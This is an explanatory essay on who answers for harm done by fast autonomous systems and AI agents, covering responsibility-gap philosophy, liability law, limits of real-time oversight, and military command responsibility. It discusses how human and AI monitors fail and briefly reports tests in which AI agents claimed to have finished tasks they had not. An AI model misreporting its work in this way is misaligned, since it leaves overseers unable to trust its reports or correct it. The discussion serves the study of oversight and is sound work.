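# Accountability for autonomous systems that act faster than people can oversee them

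## The problem of speed and scale, and the legal terms

Accountability for autonomous systems concerns who must answer for harm a machine does when no person approves each step. Trading programs and self-driving cars raised the problem early. AI agents, which pursue a goal by taking actions themselves (sending messages, moving money, changing code), now raise it in ordinary offices. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) begins with a small case. The AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine, and within a month the agent had lost money by selling metal cubes below cost and giving steep discounts to employees who asked. The sums were trivial, and the customers worked in the same building as the people running the test. Accountability gets much harder when a system takes thousands of actions, in many countries, before anyone in charge can notice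 a mistake.

The developer is the organisation that builds such a system, and the deployer is the organisation that puts it to use. One company is often both. A leader is a person in either organisation with the authority to deploy, limit or stop the system, such as a chief executive, company director, military commander or minister.

### Causing harm and answering for it

Suppose a dog-walking company sends an employee to the park with a client's dog, and the dog bites a child. The dog caused the injury, but nobody seriously blames it. Moral responsibility, the kind that makes blame fair, requires someone who understood roughly what they were doing and could have done otherwise. That may be the walker, if she was reading her phone, or the company's owner, if he knew the dog had bitten before. It may also be no one. Philosophers call the machine version of this last case a responsibility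 gap, in which a system causes harm and no person seems to meet the conditions for blame. Accountability means being required to explain an outcome to someone who can judge it and impose consequences, as when the owner has to face a licensing officer. The walker may deserve blame even if no court or official ever looks into what she did. Liability is a legal duty to pay, or to be punished, for a harm, and the owner can be liable without deserving any blame.

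This sense of accountability follows Bovens's 2007 article on the European Union, *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, which describes a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or a superior. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens includes possible consequences in the definition because without them the actor is only supplying information. So a company that publishes complete logs of its AI agent's actions is transparent, but it is accountable only if a particular body can question its people about those logs.

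Accountability in this sense is also retrospective, although Bovens adds that expecting to be held accountable affects how people behave beforehand. Judging conduct afterwards suits fast systems fairly well, because a forum does not need anyone to have watched the act. A leader who never saw the harmful action can instead account for earlier conduct: the decision to deploy the system, the permissions it had, and the warnings the leader received.

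### Negligence, strict liability, vicarious liability and intent

Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care. North Carolina's model instruction for juries, N.C.P.I.-Civil's *Negligence Issue* (2018), requires the care "which a reasonable and prudent person would use" in similar circumstances. The dog walker was probably negligent if she let the lead go slack while she typed a message. She was not if she held it short and a sound collar snapped, in which case the child's family gets nothing from her under this rule alone.

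Strict liability is liability for a harm whether or not anyone took reasonable care. Many legal systems apply it to the keepers of animals, so whoever counts as the dog's keeper would pay for the harm even if the collar snapped. *Strict Liability* (Max-EuP 2012), an entry in an encyclopedia of European private law, describes the practical difference from fault-based liability as a shift in who bears a loss that happened despite due care, from the victim to the person responsible for the danger. The entry adds that scholars now see a grey area between the two more than a clean line.

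Vicarious liability is one party's liability for a wrong done by another, most often an employer's liability for an employee's wrong. For example, a dog-walking company is liable for its walker's negligence even if the company's owner trained the walker well and was not there. The employee must normally have committed a wrong, so the doctrine is hard to apply to AI agents. If a court does not regard an AI agent as capable of negligence, there is no wrong for which the company using it can be vicariously liable.

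Most serious crimes require guilty intent, or *mens rea* ("guilty mind"). The walker has this intent if she deliberately sets the dog on the child, but the company's owner, who knew nothing about the attack, does not.

Better Markets, an American group that campaigns on financial regulation, argues that such legal doctrines all centre on a person, and that with AI the person is often missing. The criticism is fair for negligence and even more so for intent, but it is too strong for strict liability, where a court needs someone responsible for the danger but can disregard what that person knew or decided at the time.

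### Why real-time oversight fails

Real-time oversight means a person watching a system as it acts, with the power to stop it. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Wiener (1960) doubted that this would work because people react slowly, like a driver who responds only after hitting the wall. Being able to stop a machine is also not enough, because when it handles data faster than people can follow, they may not know "until too late, when to turn it off." Wiener compared the overseer to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because no signal tells him where his limbs are.

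A system that makes 1,000 decisions a second makes 86.4 million a day. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each decision, for eight hours without a break, can check 960. Reviewing every decision would therefore take 90,000 reviewers. If software flags one decision in a thousand and people review only those, the work takes 90 reviewers, a number a company might hire.

But the saving depends entirely on the flagging. If 1% of decisions are wrong, the system makes 864,000 wrong decisions a day, while the 90 reviewers see 86,400 decisions in total. Even if the flagging software never raised a false alarm, nine in ten errors would never reach a reviewer.

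What happens to the reviewers themselves is the subject of Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*. Their setting is a software company where AI agents write code and a person must approve each change. They compare G, the rate at which decisions arrive, with H, the rate at which a person can properly check them. While G stays at or below H, approval reflects understanding. Once G passes some multiple of H, the reviewer goes on approving but now relies on substitutes, such as a green tick from an automated test. Adding more tests makes this worse, on their account, since the reviewer has more ticks to look at and no more time for the code. Nobody then has both the authority to approve a decision and the capacity to understand it. (In the example above, G is 30,000 times one reviewer's H.)

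This argument is conceptual and has no measurements behind it. That review collapses at a sharp threshold, instead of getting gradually worse, is an assumption. The argument applies only where an organisation insists on approving decisions one by one. Romanchuk and Bondar suggest making someone responsible for whole batches of decisions, or for the system, which is close to a leader's job.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, calls the same decline "oversight saturation". Reviewers come to trust the machine's output too much, tire of approval requests and eventually lose the skill to judge them, possibly long before anything visibly goes wrong. Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations set a maximum load per reviewer, plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, and slow the system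 down when the queue grows too long. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) similarly proposes limiting submissions to what people can check in fields where anyone can submit AI-generated material.

Slowing the system to match its reviewers is a sound remedy, but the deployer would lose 99.9% of the system's speed, because ninety reviewers checking every decision can together keep up with only one a second.

Other AI systems can help with monitoring, but *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that a monitoring agent is open to the same failures as the agent it monitors, and that spotting a problem does not prevent it. Different models also tend to make the same errors. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

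### The harm done before anyone can stop it

Suppose the watching works and someone does press the button. The damage by then is roughly:

**wrong actions completed = action rate × error rate × (time to detect + time to decide + time to stop)**

A system that takes 1,000 actions a second with a 1% error rate completes 9,000 wrong actions during a 15-minute delay before it halts. The formula assumes a steady flow of errors, but real faults often arrive in bursts. It also only counts wrong actions, so estimating harm requires a measure of how serious each one is.

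Fifteen minutes may be optimistic. On 18 November 2025, a faulty, automatically generated file spread to every machine in the network of Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for websites. The table splits the incident into the three delays, using the timeline that Cloudflare (2025) published the same day. The last column applies each delay to the imaginary system above.

| Delay | Cloudflare's timeline | Minutes | Wrong actions at 1,000 a second, 1% error |
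|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 11:28 to 11:31 | 3 | 1,800 |
| Decide (find the cause) | 11:31 to 13:37 | 126 | 75,600 |
| Stop the spread | 13:37 to 14:24 | 47 | 28,200 |
| Total | 11:28 to 14:24 | 176 | 105,600 |

An automated test detected the problem almost at once, but engineers took two hours to identify the cause, partly because the system produced a new file every five minutes, sometimes good and sometimes bad, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Staff suspected an attack, and the company's status page happened to go down at the same moment, which seemed to confirm it. The engineers had been alerted and had the authority to act, but they didn't know what was wrong. This is one incident, and it involved no AI agent, but it suggests that better alarms alone may save little time.

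The alternative is to set advance limits, which are restrictions people put in place before a system runs, such as spending caps, narrow permissions and automatic stops. A cap on actions per minute lowers the action rate in the formula. An automatic stop removes the time a person takes to decide from the delay. A spending cap limits some kinds of loss however long people take to react.

Advance limits depend on somebody foreseeing the trouble. Gardhouse and colleagues note that an automatic kill switch needs a trigger that its designers specified beforehand, and an agent in a novel situation may do harm without setting it off. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that testers cannot list every sequence of actions open to a flexible agent, and concludes that supervision during operation is still necessary. Both arguments hold, so a careful deployer will want both advance limits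 and supervision while the agent runs. For accountability, though, advance limits have one clear advantage, because a person chose them on a known date and can explain the choice later.

### One decision, millions of acts

Copies of a faulty system make the same mistake everywhere at once, while a careless employee makes mistakes one at a time and in one place. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the security company sent out a defective update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 and withdrew it at 05:27. Windows computers that had loaded it crashed. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that this affected 8.5 million devices, under 1% of all Windows machines. That averages about 1,800 devices a second over the 78 minutes.

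The update passed an automated check because of a bug in the checker, and CrowdStrike lists trust in that checker among its reasons for releasing the update. The company later promised to send such updates to a small group of machines first and widen the release in stages, which is a limit set in advance. If the first group had contained 1% of the affected machines and the fault had appeared there, about 85,000 machines would have crashed.

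At this scale, the victims fall under different legal systems. Claimants may have to prove negligence in one country, while another applies strict liability to the same kind of crash. Each claimant also has to find a court with jurisdiction over a company that may be on another continent. Some laws address this by applying to companies abroad. The European Union's AI Act, as Gardhouse and colleagues explain, covers companies that put AI systems on the EU market, wherever they are based, and systems whose output people use inside the EU.

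A system can harm more people without anyone making more decisions. The 8.5 million crashes resulted from a release decision and the release process around it. The imbalance can be even greater with AI agents, and *Law at the Speed of AI* finds that legal accountability is under the most strain where one person, or a few, must answer for many agents. Investigators who look for the person who chose a particular harmful act may find nobody, but they can usually identify someone responsible if they start from the decision to deploy the system.

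### Acts that cannot be undone

An act is reversible if someone can restore the earlier state in time and at a bearable cost. Deleting a file that has a backup is reversible, and so is wrongly charging a customer's account. A death or the publication of a medical record is irreversible. Many acts fall in between, and whether they can be reversed can depend on who else has become involved. Reid and colleagues observe that once an agent commits its organisation to a deal with another, or hands over data, the organisation cannot undo the act alone. It needs the other side's cooperation, a contractual dispute procedure, or a court, so reversing an act that took milliseconds may take months.

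A mistake that can be reversed when it happens once can be close to irreversible when it happens thousands of times. If each of the 9,000 wrong actions above takes half an hour to correct, correcting them all takes 4,500 hours, more than two years of one person's full-time work.

Reid and colleagues recommend automated rules for low-risk, reversible actions and human review for high-impact or irreversible ones. This reserves reviewers' limited attention for the actions that most need it, provided someone has sorted the actions correctly beforehand. When an irreversible action causes harm, stopping the system can only prevent further harm, and compensation may replace very little of what the victim lost.

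This raises three questions. Why does responsibility tend to move up to leaders, who took no part in the particular act? What changes when nobody can undo the harm? And how can a court, regulator or parliament hold a leader answerable for events that no one could watch?

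## Philosophical arguments about who is responsible

Responsibility can only move up to leaders if somebody is responsible to begin with, and some philosophers think nobody is responsible for certain harms. Matthias (2004) named this problem in *The responsibility gap*. One of the paper's examples is a lift system in an office tower that learns from the building's traffic. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had been changing its own settings.

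In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons and signalled that they want to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned, and the aircraft has reasons for the attack (perhaps that guarding prisoners is expensive). A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge.

Oimann's (2023) survey of the debate on lethal autonomous weapons systems, *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, separates easy cases from hard ones. An engineer who programs a weapon to attack civilians is an easy case, because the engineer is using the machine as a tool. Only the hard cases, in which nobody acted intentionally or carelessly, could leave a responsibility gap.

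The argument that they do leave one combines Matthias and Sparrow:

1. A person is to blame for a harm only if they had enough control over it and knew, or should have known, that it might follow from what they did.
2. The maker of a learning system cannot control or predict what it does after release.
3. The operator cannot supervise it, because it works too fast or has more information than the operator.
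4. The commander, or any other leader who deploys it, gives orders that influence what it does but do not determine it.
5. The machine itself cannot be to blame, because nothing anyone does to it would count as punishment.
6. There is no other candidate.
7. So for some harms, nobody is to blame.

Matthias thinks society cannot do without autonomous machines and will have to find a way to deal with the gap in responsibility. Sparrow concludes that using autonomous weapons is wrong. He argues that a just war requires someone to answer for each death, and that blaming the commanding officer to meet this requirement would be unfair.

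### Testing the premises

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, argues mainly against the control requirement in premise 1 and denies that autonomous AI necessarily creates a responsibility gap. Its central example is a driver with epilepsy who knows she could have a seizure, drives anyway, and seriously injures a cyclist when she has one. The chapter holds that she is responsible even though she had no control of the car at that moment, because she understood the risk and decided to take it.

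The example supports a slightly weaker conclusion than the chapter draws from it. The driver fully controlled whether she got into the car, so responsibility may still require control, though that control can come before the harm. Even this conclusion weakens the argument for a responsibility gap, since somebody normally controls whether a machine goes into service.

Arguments like this one appeal to consistency. Anyone who blames the driver must also blame the person who knowingly releases an unpredictable machine, or identify a relevant difference between the two cases. Such arguments can show what would be fair, but not how a court would treat the driver or whom people actually blame after an accident. Answering those questions requires legal records and experiments.

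Premise 2, about makers, is right about particular errors. Matthias describes programmers steadily losing control as they move from writing every line, to building neural networks whose stored information nobody can read, to building systems that learn by trial and error while people use them. Systems of the last kind inevitably make errors, because that is how they learn. Many of today's AI agents run on a model that stays fixed between releases, so they do not learn this way, though they are still hard to predict. But Matthias concedes in a note that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts that learn by trial and error if it gave no proper warning. Sparrow argues that if the maker does give a warning, responsibility passes to whoever sends the machine into action anyway.

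The premise about operators is the strongest. Matthias's example is the control system for sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor building, which is too fast and has too many variables for anyone to follow. In *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, Porter (2021) imagines a passenger, Jacinta, whose self-driving car fails to detect a child among the striped shadows of trees. The car then alerts her to take over but leaves her too little time to do so. It would be hard to blame her for failing to take over in time.

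Few people will want to argue that the machine itself can be blamed. Sparrow considers docking a robot's wages or imprisoning it, but objects that punishment requires a kind of suffering that could move us to sympathy or remorse. In *Mind the Gap*, Goetze (2022) compares blaming a computer to Xerxes having the sea whipped for bad weather. Porter thinks future systems might carry a little responsibility, but not present ones.

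That leaves the leader as a candidate. The argument also covers the candidates one at a time, so it cannot rule out that several people are responsible together.

### What a commander controls

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, accepts that responsibility requires control and argues that the commander has that control. Under the paper's demanding definition, a person controls an outcome if they can give an order such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would occur if they gave the order and would not occur if they didn't.

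Suppose a commander orders a drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, and it bombs soldiers who are surrendering. The commander did not control whether the drone bombed those particular soldiers, since in similar situations it would have attacked someone else or nobody. But the drone went out only because of the order, so the commander did control the risk that it would harm someone.

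Himmelreich compares a commander to a killer who has two captives and a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer does not control which captive dies, but is obviously responsible. Commanders usually have better intentions, so Himmelreich adds the example of a mountain rescue leader who sends rangers after an injured climber. The climber and one ranger die. The leader may have done nothing wrong, but still has to answer for taking the risk.

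Instead of claiming that the commander lacked control, people who argue for a responsibility gap can say that the commander could not have foreseen the attack. Himmelreich replies that no human or machine perfectly distinguishes legitimate targets from others, and that armies test new weapons, so commanders will learn how often the weapons go wrong.

One could still object that the broader outcome includes the case where the drone bombs nothing, so controlling that outcome amounts to little more than controlling whether the drone takes off. Himmelreich accepts this and holds the commander responsible for taking a risk, but not for the particular bombing. If a dead soldier's family asked who was responsible for his death, they would get an explanation of a decision to patrol. This is a real weakness of the view, although in some cases there may be nothing more to explain.

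Himmelreich's definition also assumes that nobody else would have given the order. If a deputy would have approved the patrol anyway, the outcome no longer depends on the commander. "Someone else would have done it" is a poor excuse, so the definition is probably at fault, though Himmelreich offers it only as a sufficient condition for control. The paper leaves open when a commander who must answer for a harm also deserves blame, how improbable a harm must be to no longer count as part of the risk, and what changes when a group makes the decision.

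Sparrow argues that a merely unreliable weapon resembles long-range artillery, where the officer who orders the firing is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. He compares a machine that really chooses its targets to a child soldier, who is too independent for the officer to control and too immature to blame, and concludes that the officer is not responsible for what it does. The 2025 chapter uses the same comparison to reach the opposite conclusion, that the officer who arms the child is responsible for the civilians the child kills. The chapter's argument is stronger. Arming a child is worse than firing an inaccurate gun, partly because the officer has handed a decision about killing to someone unfit to make it.

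### Four gaps instead of one

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that the focus on blame is too narrow and distinguishes four kinds of responsibility that can be missing.

| Gap | What goes missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame, because of what they intended, knew or controlled | A crash involving an automated driving system that no individual could predict or prevent |
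| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their reasons and actions to one another | A doctor who cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis |
| Public accountability | Public bodies' explanation of their actions to a public forum | A government that relies on private AI systems, whose builders the public can hardly question |
| Active responsibility | Awareness of a duty to prevent harm, with the ability and motivation to act on it | Engineers or managers who look only at the technical benefits |

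Matthias and Sparrow argue only for the culpability gap. Even if they are right, a leader may still be able to explain to a court or a parliament why the system was running, which is the kind of accountability that matters most here. There can also be an accountability gap without a culpability gap, for example when a minister deserves blame for buying a system that nobody in the ministry can explain.

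Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that bureaucracies and corporations had already produced the culpability gap before learning machines did. They think the gap matters mainly because people who can expect to avoid blame have less reason to be careful, and because victims are less likely to receive compensation.

The 2025 chapter treats the problem as less serious. It suggests that a programmer can often prevent a repeat of the error by repairing the system, and that a community can honour a dead soldier with a funeral, so neither prevention nor respect strictly requires someone to punish. That may be right, but someone needs a reason to pay for the repair. Sparrow also thinks the soldier's family is entitled to know why he died, which they would not learn from a funeral.

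### Accepting responsibility in advance

Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that when nobody else is responsible for what a machine does, a person of high standing could agree beforehand to answer for it, whatever it does. They call this "blank check" responsibility. The person needs no other connection to the harm. In return for the prestige of the office, they give up part of their freedom, because their future will depend on what the machine does.

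The officer's agreement answers Sparrow's complaint that holding the officer responsible is unfair, but only if the officer could have refused. Agreement means little from a junior manager who must sign or lose her job. Agreement also suits some kinds of responsibility better than others. People can promise to explain, apologise, resign or pay, but they probably cannot make themselves guilty by promising to be, although someone who signs recklessly is to blame for signing.

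Requiring someone to sign for a system and answer for what it does could also help prevent failures, since that person is likely to ask how it has performed in tests. But the organisation has only appointed a scapegoat if that person can't stop the deployment when they are dissatisfied with the results.

Goetze argues that computing professionals have a duty to take responsibility for harms their systems cause, even when they are not to blame for them. The duty comes from their special connection to what they made, so it does not depend on their having signed anything to accept responsibility. The same reasoning seems to apply to leaders, who are connected to a system through the decision to use it.

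### The case for looking to leaders

When a company employs a thousand people to approve refunds, each of them makes choices, and some choose badly. If an AI agent approves the refunds instead, lower-level employees no longer make most of those choices. A leader's decision to use the agent with particular permissions and targets then governs every refund.

Leaders also decide how fast the machine runs and how many reviewers to hire, and they could have decided otherwise. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) argues that any accountability gap around military AI is "a result of deliberate or negligent institutional choice". That goes a little too far, because even a careful institution can meet a kind of failure that nobody had imagined. Leaders may also have fewer options than they appear to. Sparrow predicts that once one country has weapons that work without human oversight, every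 other country will have a powerful incentive to acquire them too.

If one purpose of holding people responsible is to prevent harm by making them careful, it makes sense to start with those whose care would have the most effect. A chief executive, for example, can order another month of testing that an engineer could only recommend. This is a good reason to make leaders explain themselves, but it does not by itself show that they deserve blame.

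Leaders also gain from deployment, through profit, promotion or military success. Someone who benefits from a system's speed has a weak case for leaving strangers to bear the losses. This supports making the organisation pay for those losses more than it supports blaming anyone, because people can benefit from something without doing wrong. Shareholders and customers also gain, for example, and few would blame them.

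Armies have long worked on some of these assumptions. The United States Army, as Himmelreich notes, makes its commanders "responsible for everything their command does or fails to do". Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues against Sparrow that the chain of command can settle who is responsible for autonomous weapons. (Criminal law sets narrower conditions for command responsibility.)

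### Many hands

The usual objection is that large organisations don't work like this. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a single automated car that involves a driver, a manufacturer, a software company, a machine-learning company, data from other drivers, and separate agencies for standards, traffic and licensing. When so many people contribute to a harm, it is unclear how to divide responsibility among them, and each may have a fair excuse. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands.

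The 2025 chapter illustrates the problem using the case of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in March 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the bulkheads on the car deck were not watertight. The chapter argues that several people were responsible, but that it was hard to find out who was responsible for what.

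The problem of many hands therefore gives little support to the conclusion that nobody is responsible. It is a stronger objection to the claim that only leaders are, because people lower down still write permissions, choose test cases and decide whether to pass on a warning. An engineer who hides a failed test from the board bears much more responsibility than the board. Porter accordingly traces responsibility both to the people who design, constrain and approve a system and to those who hand it a task on the spot.

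The more modest claim that leaders should be the first to answer still holds. A chief executive who can show that an engineer hid a test has given a good answer. Being unable to say who made which decision is not a good answer, because part of the chief executive's job was to make sure someone knew.

### Ten expected failures in ten million acts

It is unfair to blame people for what they could not foresee, so an unpredictable machine might seem to give the person in charge of it a permanent excuse. Suppose a chief executive deploys an AI agent to manage insurance policies. Tests show that it wrongly cancels a customer's policy about once in every million actions, and nobody can predict which action it will be. The executive lets it act ten million times, which takes less than three hours at 1,000 actions a second.

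Nobody could have foreseen that act number 6,204,511 would go wrong. But the expected number of failures is

**10,000,000 × 0.000001 = 10**

and the chance of having none at all, if failures are independent of each other, is

**(1 − 0.000001)^10,000,000 ≈ 0.000045**

or about 1 in 22,000. In more than 97% of such deployments there will be between 4 and 17 failures. The executive cannot name a single victim in advance but can be almost certain that there will be some.

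Matthias anticipates this reply and rejects it. He thinks that knowing 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance does not guarantee against errors, and so does not usefully answer the question of responsibility. His objection is fair if the question is who caused one particular error. But Matthias also says that a responsible person must know the particular facts about their action. The executive's action was deploying the agent, and the failure rate is a fact about that action.

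Whether the executive deserves blame depends on how well they can justify the deployment. If human clerks wrongly cancel one policy in 100,000, they would have made about 100 wrong cancellations doing the same work, so the system's ten looks like a good result, particularly if customers can get their cover back the same day. If each failure killed someone and the only benefit was cheaper paperwork, no justification would be enough. Under Porter's similar test, leaders are blameworthy if the deployment's purpose does not morally justify the risk to others, even if they estimated that risk carefully.

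The example assumes that the executive knows the failure rate, which takes a great deal of testing to establish. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than one in a million, testers need about three million acts without a failure. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the rate could still be 3 in 10,000, which would mean 3,000 wrong cancellations.

An executive who stopped at 10,000 tests may not have known that more were needed, and Goetze reports a disagreement about whether this kind of ignorance is blameworthy. Michael Zimmerman holds that ignorance is blameworthy only if it goes back to something the person knew was wrong at the time. On that view, an executive who sincerely believed that 10,000 tests were plenty is not to blame. George Sher thinks it is enough that the ignorance came from the beliefs, desires and habits that make the person who they are. Sher's view seems better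 suited to leaders, since under Zimmerman's the executive who never thinks about testing is less open to blame than the one who worries about it.

Even the 2025 chapter accepts that a responsibility gap could remain if the failure is of a kind nobody has seen before. Its examples are fairly predictable, such as a self-driving car hitting a cyclist, but an agent with access to email, payments and code can go wrong in many more ways. A leader who grants this access can expect surprises without knowing what they will be, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

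Chance can also affect how much blame a person seems to deserve, which philosophers call moral luck. Copies of one system tend to fail together. Suppose instead, then, that wrong cancellations come in bursts of 1,000, with a 1% chance of one burst during the ten million acts. The expected number is still ten. But if a hundred equally careful executives each run such a system, about 99 will see no failures and one will see a thousand, even though they all took the same risk.

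Himmelreich argues that leaders are responsible for the risks they take. If so, all hundred leaders deserve the same judgement. But only the unlucky one's system harmed anyone, and courts and parliaments rarely summon people whose systems worked. Treating the hundred alike would mean asking each to justify the risk before the system runs.

### Setting the conditions beforehand

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) builds a theory of oversight around that earlier moment. Its example is the head of a research group whose AI agent handles dozens of messages and meeting requests an hour. The agent has a good reason for each meeting it declines, such as a clash in the diary. But over a week, most of the refusals fall on students asking for supervision, a pattern she would never have approved. Checking every refusal would defeat the purpose of having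 the agent, and a review of overall patterns would come too late to help the students.

She therefore writes what Baum and colleagues call a normative agenda before the agent starts. In it she states what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, what it should consider when no rule applies, and when it must hand a decision back to her. She might tell it, for instance, that supervising students is a central part of her job. Afterwards she inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda. This is broader than setting advance limits, because the agent receives her reasons as well as her restrictions. She still supervises the agent while it runs, but mainly at the points she has chosen.

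In the insurance example, the agenda might require the agent to stop after three wrong cancellations. If someone or something detected each one immediately, the expected number would fall from ten to about three.

On this account, the person who writes an agent's agenda has "strict moral answerability", which means she must explain any harm of a kind that her role required her to guard against, even if she did nothing wrong. One objection, from the philosopher David Shoemaker, is that people cannot answer for a harm they had no opportunity to prevent when it happened. Baum and colleagues reply that she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions, and that she used it by writing the agenda. If she wrote it carelessly or never inspected the results, she can also be blamed. If the agent did not follow a sound agenda, its provider must answer for the harm.

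A leader and someone else may both have to answer for the same harm. On this view, one person's share of responsibility does not shrink when another person is also responsible. This removes one worry about looking first to leaders, which is that it lets everyone else off.

Baum and colleagues acknowledge that an agenda can produce documents that satisfy a regulator but change nothing. They also cite tests in which agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished, so the records an overseer inspects may be wrong. They advise postponing deployment of high-risk systems that nobody can oversee in this way, a decision a leader would normally make.

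The theory covers one person supervising one or more agents. It does not cover oversight shared by several people or carried out by an institution, and a large company that runs a fast system usually involves both. A board, a chief executive and a product team may each write part of the agenda, and Baum and colleagues have not yet worked out which of them should be held responsible for what it omits.

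## Law for military commanders who did not see the act

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a superior is criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates, even crimes the superior did not see. The doctrine predates autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once someone has switched them on. Several lawyers have proposed extending it to these weapons, but it fits them poorly because the people who developed it were thinking of soldiers.

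### From Yamashita to Article 28

General Tomoyuki Yamashita took command of Japan's army in the Philippines in October 1944. Over the following months Japanese troops killed tens of thousands of civilians, many of them in Manila. After the war, an American military commission tried him for failing to control those troops. Nobody accused him of ordering the killings, and he said he had not known about them. American attacks had broken his communications, and naval troops in Manila had stayed to fight after he ordered a withdrawal. The commission sentenced him to death, the US Supreme Court refused to intervene in February 1946, and the army hanged him later that month.

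The Court's majority held that a commander must take the measures within his power and appropriate in the circumstances to protect civilians and prisoners of war. The justices considered only whether the commission could lawfully try Yamashita on this charge. They did not review the evidence, so the case never settled how much a commander has to know. Justice Frank Murphy objected in dissent that the Americans were condemning Yamashita for a breakdown of control that they had worked hard to cause. A commander who loses track of a fast weapon today has less of this excuse, because the commander's own side usually chose the weapon's speed.

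Later treaties and courts set a standard for the commander's knowledge. Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, finds three elements in every version of the doctrine: the superior had a subordinate, knew or is presumed to have known of the subordinate's crimes, and failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court (ICC), adds that the crimes must result from the superior's failure to exercise proper control.

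A superior can be held liable only if they had effective control, meaning the practical ability to prevent crimes, punish them or report them to the authorities. Rank alone does not prove it. In the trial of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese rebel leader whose troops murdered, raped and looted in the Central African Republic, the ICC's judges listed ten signs of effective control. These include giving orders that troops follow, disciplining and dismissing them, sending them into battle and withdrawing them, and controlling their weapons and money.

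The trial judges convicted Bemba in 2016, but a majority of the appeal judges acquitted him in 2018, partly because the trial judges had paid too little attention to how hard it was for him to investigate troops in another country. A commander has to take the measures that were realistically available but does not have to succeed, so distance can help the defence.

### What military and civilian superiors must know

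Article 28 is stricter with military commanders than with civilian superiors such as ministers. A military commander is liable if they knew, or should have known in the circumstances, that their forces were committing or about to commit crimes. A civilian superior is liable only if they knew, or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" the crimes. The crimes must also concern activities within the civilian's responsibility and control. The earlier tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda tested military and civilian superiors alike on whether they knew or had reason to know.

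Suppose soldiers are killing prisoners. In one case, a report of the killings lies unread on their superior's desk. In the other, there is no report because the superior never arranged to receive one.

| Superior | Test | Unread report | No reporting system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any superior, Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals | Knew or had reason to know | Probably liable | Probably not liable |
| Military commander, ICC | Knew or should have known | Probably liable | Probably liable |
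| Civilian superior, ICC | Knew or consciously disregarded clear information | Probably not liable | Probably not liable |

The last column matters most for fast systems, where nobody will learn of individual acts unless someone has set up the logs and alerts. A general who uses a weapon without them cannot safely plead ignorance, but the minister who bought it perhaps can. That is an odd result when officials in the ministry may have settled much of the weapon's behaviour before the general ever received it. (Company law has its own standards for civilian executives.)

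### Treating the weapon as a subordinate

An autonomous weapon might kill civilians whom no person chose to attack. Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias argued in a 2020 article on autonomous cyber weapons that the weapon itself could be the commander's subordinate. Spadaro reports that they think a person's control over such a weapon "resembles and replicates" a commander's control over soldiers. The commander can direct the weapon, confine it to an area or a period, replace it and withdraw it.

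Spadaro replies that commanders make these decisions about every weapon they have, including howitzers, which nobody considers subordinates. Several of the ICC's signs of control, such as the power to promote or discipline, also cannot apply to a machine. Unlike machines, soldiers bring common sense and a basic morality to their training, and the threat of punishment deters them when training fails. The analogy may appeal because people readily see machines as agents. Spadaro cites a study in which staff of the Dutch defence ministry attributed more agency to an autonomous weapon than to a drone with a human operator, but this perception does not change the weapon's legal status.

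Command responsibility requires an underlying crime. Deliberately attacking civilians is a war crime, but a machine cannot have the guilty mind that the crime requires. Buchan and Tsagourias answer that the outward act is enough. They rely on cases where a subordinate is excused from blame, for example because of a serious mental illness. On one view of the law, the superior is still liable for failing to stop the subordinate.

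Spadaro objects that such excuses are exceptional, whereas a machine can never have a guilty mind. But rarity does not seem to be the important difference, since a commander who knowingly sends a psychotic soldier into a village is at fault however rare the illness is. It matters more that the soldier may well intend to kill the villagers, even if his illness excuses him from blame. When a weapon misidentifies a school bus as a tank, neither the weapon nor any person intends to hit a bus, so the commander has only failed to prevent an accident.

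The duty to punish is also hard to apply to autonomous weapons. Article 28 requires superiors to prevent crimes, repress them and submit them to the authorities. Buchan and Tsagourias think reprogramming or deactivating a weapon could serve the purposes of punishment. Spadaro denies that either would serve retribution, deterrence, rehabilitation or incapacitation. This goes slightly too far, because deactivating a weapon does incapacitate it. But a commander still can't send a weapon to a court, and reprogramming it looks much more like a repair than a punishment.

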